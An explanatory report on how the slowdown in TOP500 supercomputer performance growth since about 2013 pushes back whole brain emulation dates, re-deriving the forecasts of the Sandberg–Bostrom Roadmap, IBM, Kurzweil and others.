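# Slowing supercomputer growth and what it does to brain emulation dates

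## What supercomputer rankings and brain emulation forecasts measure

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology in which a computer runs a model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), usually called the Roadmap, sets out the standard account of how it would work: scan the structure of a brain in fine detail, build software from the scan, and run the software on suitable hardware. The report grew out of a workshop that Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute held in May 2007.

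In brain emulation research, a simulation reproduces what a system puts out, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory only if the writer did. Emulation takes a lot of computing power because the computer has to keep track of the brain's parts, and a human brain has on the order of 10^15 connections between neurons.

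Turning brain scans into a model and running that model both take a lot of computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom named the computing power needed to run the model in real time, along with funding for scanning facilities, as the factors most likely to limit large simulations. Several authors before 2010 therefore dated emulation by extrapolating the growth of the world's fastest supercomputers, which were then becoming ten times faster about every 3.7 years. Since about 2013, a tenfold increase has taken roughly seven years. If the computing power required stays fixed, this slower growth would delay the date when supercomputers reach it.

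### FLOPS and the Linpack test

The usual unit of speed is the FLOPS, one floating-point operation per second. A floating-point operation adds or multiplies two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, with significant digits and an exponent. Supercomputing traditionally uses 64 bits per number (FP64), enough for about sixteen decimal digits. Arithmetic on 16-bit numbers (FP16) is faster but much less precise. A petaflops machine performs 10^15 operations per second, and an exascale machine performs at least 10^18 (one exaflops).

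A computer's speed depends on the program it runs, so a ranking needs a standard test. The TOP500 has ranked the 500 fastest supercomputers submitted to it every June and November since 1993. It uses the Linpack test, which the computer scientist Jack Dongarra introduced. The machine solves a set of linear equations, A x = b, where A is a dense table of random coefficients (hardly any are zero).

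TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* specifies the method as well as the problem. The program must split A, the table of coefficients, into two triangular tables, swapping rows to limit rounding errors. This takes about (2/3)n³ operations for n equations, and the machine's speed is that count divided by the running time. Ten million equations, for example, need about 6.7 × 10^20 operations, so a machine that finishes in eleven minutes has run at roughly 10^18 FLOPS. Operators may choose the n that suits their machine best, but they may not use algorithms that need fewer operations, or do the work at lower precision and correct the answer afterwards.

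A machine's measured performance, which the list calls Rmax, is the best speed it reaches on this test. Its peak performance, Rpeak, is the theoretical speed it would reach if its arithmetic units were never idle. The choice of measure can change the order of the ranking. In TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), which accompany the June list, the Chinese machine LineShine ranks first with a measured 2.198 exaflops, about 80% of its 2.736 peak. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has a higher peak of 2.821 exaflops but ranks second because it measured 1.809, or 64% of its peak. The choice matters less for trends. Sandberg and Bostrom got the same growth rate from the 1993–2008 lists with either measure.

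According to TOP500, no other realistic application gets closer to a machine's peak than Linpack, and a machine's rank is no guide to its performance on other work. A companion test called HPCG solves equations whose coefficients are mostly zeros, so it spends much of its time fetching data from memory. LineShine reached 22 petaflops on HPCG, one hundredth of its Linpack score. On HPL-MxP, a Linpack variant that allows lower-precision arithmetic, El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops and LineShine reached 7.9.

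Brain models also need a lot of memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse brain needs around 0.1 petaflops and one to two terabytes of memory. A single recent graphics chip can do that much arithmetic, but the chips with the most memory hold 288 gigabytes. So a forecast that compares an emulation's operation count with a Linpack score tends to give dates that are too early, unless the emulation can use less precise arithmetic than Linpack requires.

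### Three ways to read the list

"Supercomputer growth" can refer to the performance of the top system on the TOP500 list, the 500th system, or the aggregate performance of all 500. *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List* (Strohmaier, 2018), by one of the list's compilers, plots all three from the first list onwards. The figures for the latest list, from November 2026, come from the Tom's Hardware article *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers*.

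| Series | June 1993 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top system | 59.7 gigaflops (5.97 × 10^10) | 2.198 exaflops (2.198 × 10^18) |
| 500th system | 422 megaflops (4.22 × 10^8) | 2.857 petaflops (2.857 × 10^15) |
| Aggregate | 1.17 teraflops (1.17 × 10^12) | 19.57 exaflops (1.957 × 10^19) |

The speed of the top system rises in jumps, since one government's purchase can double it and then nothing may happen for years. The speed of the 500th system rises more steadily because it depends on hundreds of buyers. Between June and November 2026 the ten fastest machines did not change, while the speed needed to enter the list rose by 7.3% and the aggregate by 4.4%. Even those gains were slow, and TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems, the fewest ever. The aggregate covers all 500 systems, but the five exascale machines currently supply about 38% of it.

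The gap between the fastest supercomputer and the 500th has also grown, from a factor of about 140 in 1993 to about 770 now. A forecast therefore has to specify which machine the emulation project can use.

### Decade time

Sandberg and Bostrom describe growth by its decade time, the number of years that performance takes to grow tenfold. The word "decade" here means a factor of ten and has nothing to do with ten years. For a decade time of D years:

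- doubling time = D × log₁₀ 2, or D divided by 3.32
- yearly growth = 10^(1/D) − 1
- years needed to grow by a factor F = D × log₁₀ F

If D, the time performance takes to grow tenfold, is 3.7 years, performance doubles every 1.1 years and grows by about 86% a year. If D is seven years, performance doubles every 2.1 years and grows by about 39% a year.

The last formula converts a growth rate into a date. If a task needs a machine a thousand times faster than the best one available, the wait is 11.1 years at the faster growth rate and 21 years at the slower one, because a thousand is three factors of ten. Each further factor of ten adds another 3.3 years to the difference. Slower growth therefore barely changes forecast dates that were already close, and delays distant ones the most.

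### Emulation levels and their FLOPS

How far short the machines fall depends on how much of the brain's workings the model has to include. The Roadmap lists eleven levels of emulation, from broad functional modules at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted this scale from one proposed by John Fiala, a workshop participant. In an informal poll, most participants expected emulation to need detail at levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need detail at level 8 or 9.

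A level 4 model consists of spiking neurons, which add up incoming signals and fire, joined by connections whose strength can change. Level 5 adds electrophysiology by dividing each neuron into short sections called compartments and simulating the voltage, currents and ion concentrations in each. Level 6 also includes metabolites and neurotransmitters, the chemicals that the cell processes or uses for signalling.

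The FLOPS figure for each level is the number of elements in the model, times the operations needed to update one element once, times the updates needed per second of brain activity.

| Level | Things to update | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOPS in the Roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
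| 6, metabolites | 10^18 (10^16 compartments × 100 substances) | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |

The three factors in the top row, for level 4, multiply to 10^19, ten times the printed figure of 10^18. Sandberg and Bostrom do not explain the difference, but their date for level 4 fits 10^18, so that is the figure to use when re-dating their forecast. The level 5 factors multiply to the printed figure only if each update covers a whole compartment. Sandberg and Bostrom also list ten state variables per compartment, and counting those separately would raise the total to 10^23.

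Sandberg and Bostrom call these rough numbers "quite debatable" and collect other people's estimates of the brain's computing capacity. Those range from 10^12 operations a second, scaled up from the retina, to 10^28, which assumes that protein structures inside the cells do the computing. More recently, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron with a simple model takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOPS. If a human neuron takes the same, the Roadmap's 10^11 neurons would need between 3 × 10^16 and 4 × 10^17 FLOPS, somewhat below the level 4 figure. There is no comparable agreement on whether level 4 is detailed enough, which matters far more because going from level 4 to level 5 multiplies the requirement by ten thousand.

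Sandberg and Bostrom were not very worried about errors of this kind because, by their reckoning, a tenfold mistake moves the date by only about five years. That argument weakens as supercomputer growth slows, since the same mistake then moves the date by more years.

### Real time

All the FLOPS figures above assume that the emulation runs in real time. The real-time ratio is the number of seconds of computing needed to simulate one second of brain activity, so a ratio of 1 is real time and a ratio of 100 is a hundred times slower.

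Running an emulation more slowly reduces the required computing speed in proportion. The fastest machine of 2008, at one petaflops, could in principle have run a level 4 model at a ratio of 1,000, or about seventeen minutes for each second of brain activity, if the model fit in memory. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that level 4 needs 8,000 terabytes. Their definition of emulation allows for a difference in speed, so accepting a ratio of 1,000 could bring the forecast forward by 11.1 years at the old growth rate, but simulating a single day would take nearly three years.

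### Why forecasters used supercomputers

Ordinary computers were far from meeting these requirements. By Sandberg and Bostrom's fit, a dollar bought about 2.3 million FLOPS of off-the-shelf computing in 2007, so a million dollars' worth was about 430,000 times too slow for level 4, while the fastest supercomputer was only 1,000 times too slow. Supercomputers were also improving faster, because their builders kept adding processors while the processors got better.

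The TOP500 has measured supercomputers the same way twice a year since 1993, and for years the results fell close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. At about the time growth began to slow, TOP500 looked back over twenty years of lists and called the series "an exceptionally reliable tool for forecasting developments in performance".

The third reason was that Sandberg and Bostrom expected whole brain emulation to be a major research project, which would very likely have access to a TOP500 machine. Neuroscientists had already run models on several of the leading ones, and other users could share the cost. For a cautious estimate they assumed the 500th machine, which in 2008 ran at about nine teraflops and cost on the order of $10 million. Faster machines on the list offered up to a hundred times more computing power. With tenfold growth every 3.7 years, a factor of a hundred takes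 7.4 years, so even if growth were perfectly steady, the date would depend on which machine the project could use.

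## Working out what the old forecasts assumed

A forecast that dates brain emulation by computer growth needs four numbers. The requirement is the FLOPS that the emulation uses. The starting performance is the speed of some machine, or the speed that a dollar bought, in a known year. The growth rate is the decade time D. The budget is the money that the project can spend, or the machine that it can use. They combine like this:

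date = starting year + D × log₁₀(requirement ÷ (FLOPS per dollar × budget))

If the forecaster picks a machine instead of a sum of money, that machine's FLOPS replaces the product at the end of the formula.

Forecasters often publish a date with only two or three of these numbers, and a reader can then work backwards through the formula to find the missing one. The Roadmap is the best place to start because Sandberg and Bostrom printed their inputs. Their processing table gives two dates for each emulation level from 3 to 10, and recomputing all sixteen shows that half are listed under the wrong budget.

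### Where the growth rates came from

Sandberg and Bostrom list three decade times: 3.7 years for supercomputer price-performance, 3.9 years for raw supercomputer performance, and 6.4 years for commodity (off-the-shelf) computers. They built the table from the 3.7-year and 6.4-year figures to get an optimistic date and a cautious one.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) a dollar could buy grew tenfold every 6.4 years. They started with John McCallum's dataset of processor prices and speeds, which measures speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). After adjusting for inflation, they found that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years. But emulation needs floating-point arithmetic, and in their fits FLOPS grew roughly as MIPS to the power 0.88, so FLOPS per dollar took about 5.6 / 0.88 = 6.4 years to grow tenfold.

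They also fitted Linpack performance per dollar directly. The data were noisier, and the fit gave a tenfold improvement every 7.7 years, with a confidence interval of 6.5 to 9.2. The "cautious" 6.4 years therefore assumes slightly faster growth than any value in that interval. Using 7.7 instead would move the commodity date for level 4 (spiking neurons) from 2042 to 2050.

The 3.7-year figure comes from the TOP500 lists of 1993 to 2008, which record speeds but no prices. Sandberg and Bostrom had one price, about $100 million for Roadrunner, the Los Alamos National Laboratory machine that had just passed one petaflops. They divided its speed by its price and projected that the result would grow tenfold every 3.7 years. This assumes that the world's fastest computer will always cost about $100 million. If top machines get more expensive, some of their growth in speed comes from extra spending,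 and a project with a fixed budget has to wait longer than the formula implies.

### The commodity dates

For commodity computers the formula is

MFLOPS per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88 × (t − 2007) ÷ 5.6)

where t is the year and one MFLOPS is a million FLOPS. In 2007, then, $1 million bought 2.33 × 10^12 FLOPS. Level 4 needs 10^18, which is 430,000 times more, or 5.63 factors of ten. At 6.36 years each (5.6 ÷ 0.88, before rounding), the wait is 35.8 years and the date is 2042.8. The table has 2042, so Sandberg and Bostrom seem to have dropped the fraction.

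Level 5, which adds the electrical behaviour of neuron compartments, needs another factor of 10,000 and gives a date of 2068.3. Level 6, with metabolites, gives 2087.4. These match the table's 2068 and 2087. The other five commodity dates also match, so the $1 million label on this column is right.

The dates are much less certain than a single year suggests. Sandberg and Bostrom give a range of 3.5 to 8.7 years for the 5.6-year figure, which they found by fitting the trend to separate twenty-year periods. That range puts level 4 emulation anywhere from 2029 to 2062. They also give a second, more pessimistic commodity formula, in which FLOPS grow as MIPS to the power 0.8 and a machine that costs ten times as much is only 6.3 times as fast. With that formula, $1 million buys a level 4 emulation in 2054.

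### The supercomputer dates need a $100 million machine

The supercomputer formula is simpler:

MFLOPS per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((t − 2008) ÷ 3.7)

The 10.26 is the number of teraflops that $1 million bought in 2008, based on Roadrunner's 1.026 petaflops for $100 million. Level 4 needs about 97,500 times as much, which is 4.99 factors of ten. At 3.7 years per factor of ten, that takes 18.5 years, which gives a date of mid-2026.

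The table gives 2019 for level 4 under a heading that specifies $1 million, but that date follows only if the calculation starts from the whole of Roadrunner. Level 4 then requires a machine 975 times faster, an increase of 2.99 factors of ten, which takes 11.1 years.

| Level | Date in the Roadmap | Formula with $1 million | Formula with $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neurons | 2019 | 2026 | 2019 |
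| 5, electrophysiology | 2033 | 2041 | 2033 |
| 6, metabolites | 2044 | 2052 | 2044 |

All eight dates in the supercomputer column fit the $100 million machine, and none fits $1 million. The entry for level 3, a coarser model that needs 10^15 FLOPS, is "2008", and its footnote names Roadrunner. Nobody could have bought Roadrunner for $1 million. (The footnote also puts the machine's speed at 1.7 petaflops. With that starting speed the level 4 date would be 2018, so the table must use the 1.026 in the formula.)

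The column as printed makes emulation look a hundred times cheaper than Sandberg and Bostrom calculated. The $1 million date is 7.4 years later than the printed one, because a hundredfold gain takes that long at this growth rate.

The mislabel also makes the adjustment for bigger budgets wrong. Below the table, Sandberg and Bostrom say to subtract 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates for a "Manhattan project" that spends $1 billion. That would be correct if the column assumed $1 million, because $1 billion is three factors of ten larger. But the column already assumes $100 million, so the correct subtraction is 3.7 years, which moves a real-time level 4 emulation from 2019 to 2015. Subtracting 11.1 years gives 2008, when by their own formula $1 billion bought only ten petaflops, a hundredth of what level 4 needs.

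The two columns also use different budgets, which makes their dates hard to compare directly. The level 4 dates, 2042 for commodity computers and 2019 for supercomputers, are 23 years apart, partly because supercomputers improve faster in the forecasts and partly because their budget is a hundred times larger. With $1 million on both sides the gap is 16 years, and with $100 million on both sides it is 11 years, because commodity computers then reach level 4 in 2030.

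The calculations behind 2019, 2033 and 2044 are still sound for a project that has the world's fastest computer to itself, since the TOP500 tracks that machine. Levels 4, 5 and 6 need three, seven and ten tenfold increases over Roadrunner's speed, so each extra year that a tenfold increase takes delays them by about three, seven and ten years respectively.

The starting performance is also uncertain because it is based on a single machine, Roadrunner. Sandberg and Bostrom put the uncertainty in price-performance at a factor of ten or more in any given year. Microwulf, a small home-built cluster from 2007, cost $48 per gigaflops, about half of Roadrunner's $97, while a Sun mainframe cost more than $496. A footnote mentions a debate over whether consumer graphics chips already cost about $0.20 per gigaflops. If they did, and if an emulation could run on them, the $1 million date for level 4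 would move ten years earlier, to 2016.

### Storage dates are not emulation dates

Sandberg and Bostrom list the earliest years for memory in a separate table. Memory per dollar was growing tenfold every 4.8 years, and $1 million would buy enough for levels 4 and 5 in 2019 and for level 6 in 2029. The project could hold the model in working memory by those years, but the table does not show when it could run the model in real time.

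At least one summary of the Roadmap has quoted its storage dates, 2019 for level 4 and 2029 for level 6, as its forecasts. The mistake is easy to make because the storage table comes first and the processing table also gives 2019 for level 4. That match is a coincidence, since the storage date assumes $1 million and the processing date assumes $100 million. For level 6, the processing date is 2044, fifteen years after the storage date.

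The memory and processing dates differ more at the higher levels because added detail increases arithmetic far more than memory. Going from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the memory by 125 and the FLOPS by ten million. An emulation needs enough of both, so it becomes possible only at the later date, which in the Roadmap is the processing date.

### A units slip in the formula for the 500th machine

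For a project that could only get a computer at the bottom of the TOP500, Sandberg and Bostrom give

FLOPS = 8.996 × 10^6 × 10^((t − 2008) ÷ 3.92)

The constant is in MFLOPS, so the correct starting value is 8.996 × 10^12 FLOPS, the speed of the 500th fastest supercomputer of 2008. If the constant were in FLOPS, that machine would have run at only nine million FLOPS, slower than an ordinary desktop computer.

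The printed formula gives 2051 for level 4, and the corrected formula gives 2027. The printed version omits six factors of ten, each worth 3.92 years, which makes a difference of 23.5 years. The corrected date is close to the 2026 calculated for a $1 million machine from Roadrunner's price-performance, although Sandberg and Bostrom put the cost of the 500th machine at around $10 million. By their figures, that machine delivered about 0.9 MFLOPS per dollar, less than a tenth of Roadrunner's figure.

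### Limits that the Roadmap expected

Sandberg and Bostrom gave all these dates "assuming that Moore's law continues unchanged". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though people often use the name for any steady exponential growth in computing. The Roadmap also explains why this assumption might fail.

Sandberg and Bostrom warned that adding ever more processors might conflict with the requirements of "energy, cooling and space in the near future", and that better chips might not lead to better supercomputers. They also cited a 2004 study by DeBenedictis, which found that heat would become the main problem for massively parallel computers in ten to twenty years. Heat would be a particular problem for brain emulation, which has to update most of its data at every time step and so cannot leave much of the hardware idle and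 cool.

DeBenedictis expected machines after 2016 to reach somewhere between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOPS. Level 4 needs the bottom of this range, level 5 needs ten times the top, and level 6 needs ten thousand times the top. So the dates of 2033 and 2044 depend on some technology replacing the one whose limits DeBenedictis studied. Sandberg and Bostrom thought such a replacement was fairly likely, because computing had already moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits while growth stayed on trend, and companies with a lot at stake would pay to close the gaps. They thought growth was more likely to end for market reasons, such as weaker demand, costlier factories or longer development times.

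They also noticed that memory was growing in size much faster than in speed. Memory per dollar grew tenfold in 4.8 years, but the time needed to fetch an item took 18.9 years to improve tenfold. They suggested using many processors, each with its own memory, instead of a few very powerful ones. Their dates count only arithmetic, so they don't reflect the slower improvement in memory speed.

Two of their assumptions made the forecast more cautious. The first was that algorithms would not improve, so models would grow only as fast as computers did. They wrote that computing power would probably stop being the limit if someone found a method whose computing needs grew more slowly than the size of the model. The second assumption was that the emulation would run in real time.

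### Izhikevich's 2016

Eugene Izhikevich, then at The Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, started from a simulation he had run. *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, a note on his website, describes a model with 10^11 spiking neurons and almost 10^15 connections, which he finished running in October 2005. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days on a cluster of 27 3 GHz processors, about 4.3 million times slower than real time.

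TCU 360's *Researcher imitates real brain activity* reports a lecture in which Izhikevich said that he and his colleagues might simulate a model of this size in real time by 2016, with just under a million processors. The article doesn't give the growth rate he assumed, but it follows from his other numbers. Running the 2005 model in real time would have taken 27 × 4.3 million, or about 117 million, of the 2005 processors. To do the same with a million processors in 2016, each would have to be about 117 times faster. Over eleven years, that is a tenfold increase every 5.3 years, or a doubling every nineteen months, close to the eighteen months that people often quote for Moore's law.

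The requirement has to be inferred too. If each processor did one floating-point operation per clock tick, the 27 processors ran at 8.1 × 10^10 FLOPS, and a real-time simulation would need about 3.5 × 10^17 FLOPS. This is about a third of the Roadmap's level 4 figure, and the Roadmap's supercomputer trend reaches it in 2017. Izhikevich's date is therefore consistent with 2019, even though he assumed slower growth. He offset the slower growth by assuming a lower requirement and a very large number of processors.

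His model was the size of a human brain but not a copy of one. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the program generated random connections as it ran, so it did not have to store 10^15 of them. The 2016 date accounts only for computing load.

### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that a technological singularity, a profound break in human capability, would come around 2045. He projected how much computation $1,000 would buy and multiplied it by the world's spending on computing, rather than extending the trend for the fastest machines. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument with page numbers.

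In this reconstruction, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. The world spends $10^12 a year on computing by then, a billion times as much, so each year's new hardware adds at least 10^26 calculations per second. Kurzweil took 10^26 as the capacity of all living human brains together, or roughly 10^16 per person, which is close to his 1999 estimate of 2 × 10^16. The Roadmap classes that 1999 estimate as level 4.

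The 2045 date comes from requiring a year's new hardware to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the threshold should be a billion, or why nothing disruptive would happen in the early 2030s, when a year's new hardware already matches humanity. The forecast also implies that $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, a billion times as much as in the early 2030s. At that rate, the computing power $1,000 buys grows tenfold in less than two years.

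Sandberg and Bostrom fitted the historical data in Kurzweil's 1999 book and found tenfold growth every 6.7 years, so Kurzweil's forecast depends on growth speeding up sharply. If a calculation counts as one floating-point operation, their commodity trend reaches 10^17 FLOPS for $1,000 in about 2055, more than twenty years after Kurzweil's date.

Kurzweil's Turing test forecast requires software as well as hardware, which he called "necessary but not sufficient." He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, which he thought was also advancing exponentially. The forecast depends on the price of ordinary computing and on how fast neuroscience advances, so a slowdown in the TOP500 does not directly imply later dates.

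### IBM's 2019

In November 2009, a team at IBM announced a simulation of 1.6 billion neurons and nearly 9 trillion connections. The team's paper, *The Cat is Out of the Bag*, won the Gordon Bell Prize for high-performance computing. The project's leader explained the team's forecast for human-scale simulation in a set of questions and answers (Modha 2009). The team extended the TOP500's performance trend lines for the fastest machine, the 500th machine and the combined total by ten years. They concluded that a human-scale simulation might be possible in close to real time in 2019, on a machine with one exaflops of computing speed and four petabytes of memory.

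The requirement comes from a simulation of about 4.5% of a human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The simulation ran at 1/83 of real time on Dawn, a Blue Gene computer with 0.5 petaflops and 144 terabytes of memory. Scaling up to the whole cortex in real time gives 0.5 petaflops × 83 ÷ 0.045, or about 0.92 exaflops. Memory scales to 3.2 petabytes, which the team rounded up to four.

Gizmodo reported that Modha needed 1,000 times more computing power and expected to have it by 2019 if supercomputers kept growing at the rate of the previous twenty years. He called the result "inevitable". The Roadmap's calculation for level 4 is the same, with three factors of ten from a petaflops machine in 2008, at 3.7 years each. The forecast assumed the use of the world's largest supercomputer and didn't give a price.

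IBM's exaflops and the Roadmap's measure different things, however. Sandberg and Bostrom counted the operations that the model needs. IBM counted the capacity of a machine that took a certain time to run the model, which includes whatever the processors wasted while waiting for memory or messages. Ananthanarayanan (2009), the prize-winning paper, also assigns the human cortex 20 billion neurons and 200 trillion connections, a fifth of the Roadmap's number for each. Scaling IBM's figure up to 10^15 connections would add about two and a half years.

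The computing power needed per connection was not settled either. For an earlier model the size of a rat's cortex, Modha (2007) calculated that a near real-time run on the available machine could use at most 175 FLOPS per connection. The actual run was ten times slower than real time. The 2009 figures come to about 4,600 FLOPS of machine capacity per connection, partly because the newer model used time steps ten times shorter. The choice of time step alone can therefore change the requirement by up to a factor of ten, or 3.7 years at the old growth rate.

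The IBM team said clearly that they were not emulating a cat, and Modha wrote that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat". Each neuron had a single compartment, and the wiring followed statistics from mammalian cortex instead of a scan of any one animal.

Time reported that IBM expected to need 880,000 processors. If that figure was for a one-exaflop machine, each processor had to deliver about 1.1 teraflops, more than 300 times as much as each of the 147,456 processors in Dawn. The plan would then have depended mostly on faster processors, since it called for only about six times as many.

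### Meuer's 2019, and why Markram's drops out

In 2012, Computer Weekly's *Supercomputers will reach 'exascale' speeds within decade* reported that Hans Werner Meuer, a co-founder of the TOP500, also expected exascale machines in 2019 and predicted they would be powerful enough to simulate the human brain. He cited Moore's law as a doubling every eighteen months, or a tenfold increase every five years. Growth at that rate from Roadrunner's petaflops would reach an exaflops around 2023, so the 2019 date depends on the faster growth of the TOP500 itself.

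The neuroscientist Henry Markram led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, which built detailed computer models of brain tissue. Boston University's *Mind over matter* quotes him as saying in 2006 that the project "may not be completed in our lifetime". By July 2009 he claimed that a detailed, functional artificial human brain could be built within ten years, according to a news story reproduced in Science and Reason's *Brain simulation* (2009). Scientific American remarked that he and Modha apparently agreed on 2019.

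Neither account of the 2009 claim includes a FLOPS figure, a starting machine or a growth rate, so the claim cannot be re-dated. It also fits the hardware trend poorly. Blue Brain's models divided neurons into compartments, which puts them at level 5, and the Roadmap's supercomputer date for level 5 is 2033. Sandberg and Bostrom list a Blue Brain model of 10,000 neurons on a 22.4-teraflops machine, but not how fast it ran. Even if it ran in real time, simulating 10^11 such neurons at that speed would need 2.2 × 10^20 FLOPS, which the old trend reaches in 2027. Markram must have been counting on a simpler model or on something other than the growth of the fastest computers.

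With Markram set aside, three forecasts still agree on 2019. They are nearly the same forecast, because Sandberg and Bostrom, IBM and Meuer all asked when the world's fastest computer would reach an exaflops and relied on the growth trend in the same list. Their agreement is therefore little evidence on whether an exaflops is enough for a brain, and an error in the trend would shift all three dates.

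The table shows each forecast in the same four terms. Values marked "inferred" follow from the forecaster's other numbers.

| Forecast | Requirement | Starting performance | Decade time | Budget | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, supercomputers | Level 4: 10^18 FLOPS; level 5: 10^22; level 6: 10^25 | 1.026 petaflops in 2008 | 3.7 years | Fastest machine, about $100 million (labelled $1 million) | 2019; 2033; 2044 |
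| Sandberg and Bostrom, commodity computers | Same as above | 2.33 MFLOPS per dollar in 2007 | 6.4 years | $1 million | 2042; 2068; 2087 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 500th machine, units corrected | Level 4: 10^18 FLOPS | 9 teraflops in 2008 | 3.92 years | About $10 million | 2027 (inferred) |
| Izhikevich, in TCU 360 | About 3.5 × 10^17 FLOPS (inferred) | 27 processors, 4.3 million times slower than real time, in 2005 | 5.3 years per processor (inferred) | Just under a million processors | 2016 |
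| Kurzweil, in AI Impacts | 10^26 calculations per second for all human brains, then a billion times more | 10^17 per $1,000 in the early 2030s (itself a forecast) | Under 2 years after that (inferred) | World spending of $10^12 a year | Early 2030s; 2045 |
| IBM, in Modha | 10^18 FLOPS and 4 petabytes, human cortex only | About a petaflops (inferred) | About 3.7 years, from the TOP500 | Largest supercomputer | 2019 |
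| Meuer, in Computer Weekly | 10^18 FLOPS | Not given | Faster than the 5 years he cited (inferred) | Fastest machine | 2019 |

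## Measuring how much supercomputer growth has slowed

The forecasts that put human-scale simulation in 2019 all assumed that the TOP500 trend of 1993 to 2008 would continue. That trend held until 2013 for the fastest machine and for the list's combined performance, but growth at the bottom of the list slowed in 2008 and has slowed again since. A few published totals and the decade-time formula are enough to measure both breaks in the trend.

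### The record from 1993 to 2026

The figures for 1993 and 2018 come from Strohmaier, and most of the others come from the summaries TOP500 published with its lists for June 2008, June 2013, November 2013 and June 2026. The November 2020 totals are from TOP500 (2020). The figure for the 500th system of November 2025 comes from *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026), a personal blog post that quotes TOP500. Tom's Hardware gives the latest totals.

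| List | Top system | 500th system | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | CM-5, 59.7 gigaflops | 422 megaflops | 1.17 teraflops |
| June 2008 | Roadrunner, 1.026 petaflops | 9.0 teraflops | 11.7 petaflops |
| June 2013 | Tianhe-2, 33.86 petaflops | 96.6 teraflops | 223 petaflops |
| November 2013 | Tianhe-2, 33.86 petaflops | 117.8 teraflops | 250 petaflops |
| June 2018 | Summit, 122.3 petaflops | 716 teraflops | 1.21 exaflops |
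| November 2020 | Fugaku, 442 petaflops | 1.32 petaflops | 2.43 exaflops |
| November 2025 | El Capitan, 1.809 exaflops | 2.57 petaflops | 14.99 exaflops |
| June 2026 | LineShine, 2.198 exaflops | 2.66 petaflops | 18.74 exaflops |
| November 2026 | LineShine, 2.198 exaflops | 2.857 petaflops | 19.57 exaflops |

Two other machines led the list between the 2020 and 2025 rows. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first exascale machine on the list in June 2022, at 1.1 exaflops. El Capitan replaced it in November 2024 with 1.742 exaflops, and still had that score on the June 2025 list, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025).

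### Decade times before and after 2013

Tianhe-2 in June 2013 was 567,000 times faster than the CM-5 in June 1993, an average of one tenfold increase every 3.5 years. LineShine in June 2026 was only 65 times faster than Tianhe-2, so the average time for a tenfold increase had risen to 7.2 years.

The aggregate grew by 5.28 factors of ten between June 1993 and June 2013, so its decade time (the average time it took to grow tenfold) was 3.8 years. It grew another 88-fold, or 1.94 factors of ten, in the 13.4 years to November 2026, so its decade time rose to 6.9 years. Annual growth fell from 84% to 40%.

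Strohmaier's 2018 slides provide a rough check on these results. They show a thousandfold gain taking 11 years at the list's old average rate, 15 years under Moore's law (here, a doubling every eighteen months), and 20 years at the rate since 2013. The corresponding times for a tenfold gain are 3.7, 5 and 6.7 years.

Splitting the record into shorter periods shows where each series changed. All the entries are decade times in years.

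| Period | Top system | 500th system | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 to June 2008 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| June 2008 to June 2013 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| June 2013 to June 2018 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| June 2018 to November 2026 | 6.7 | 14.0 | 7.0 |
| *June 1993 to June 2013* | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| *June 2013 to November 2026* | 7.4 | 9.1 | 6.9 |

The aggregate's growth rate has one clear break, in 2013, and is nearly constant within the periods before and after it. The top system's growth rate also changed in 2013, but its rates for the two later periods differ a lot, mostly because of which machines happened to lead the list in 2013 and 2018.

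Performance growth for the 500th system has slowed repeatedly, and since June 2018 it has been only about 18% a year. At that rate a tenfold gain takes fourteen years. A tenfold gain about every seven years fits the fastest machine and the list as a whole, but it is too optimistic for an emulation project that could only afford a machine near the bottom of the list.

### The breaks of 2008 and 2013

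TOP500's *Chinas Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Retains Top Spot* (June 2014) described the first break. The speed of the 500th system grew by 90% a year between 1994 and 2008, but by only 55% a year in the five years before the 2014 list. A tenfold increase takes 3.6 years at the first rate and 5.3 years at the second.

The Next Platform (2019), a trade publication, dates this break to the June 2008 list, when the 500th system fell very slightly short of its expected speed. The slowdown was hard to see at the time. TOP500 reported that the June 2008 list had the largest turnover in its history, and in June 2009 the 500th system ran at 17.1 teraflops, 90% faster than a year earlier. The slower pace is clear only after that, with growth averaging 54% a year between June 2009 and June 2013. The old and new trend lines therefore cross in roughly 2008, though 2009 would fit the totals about as well.

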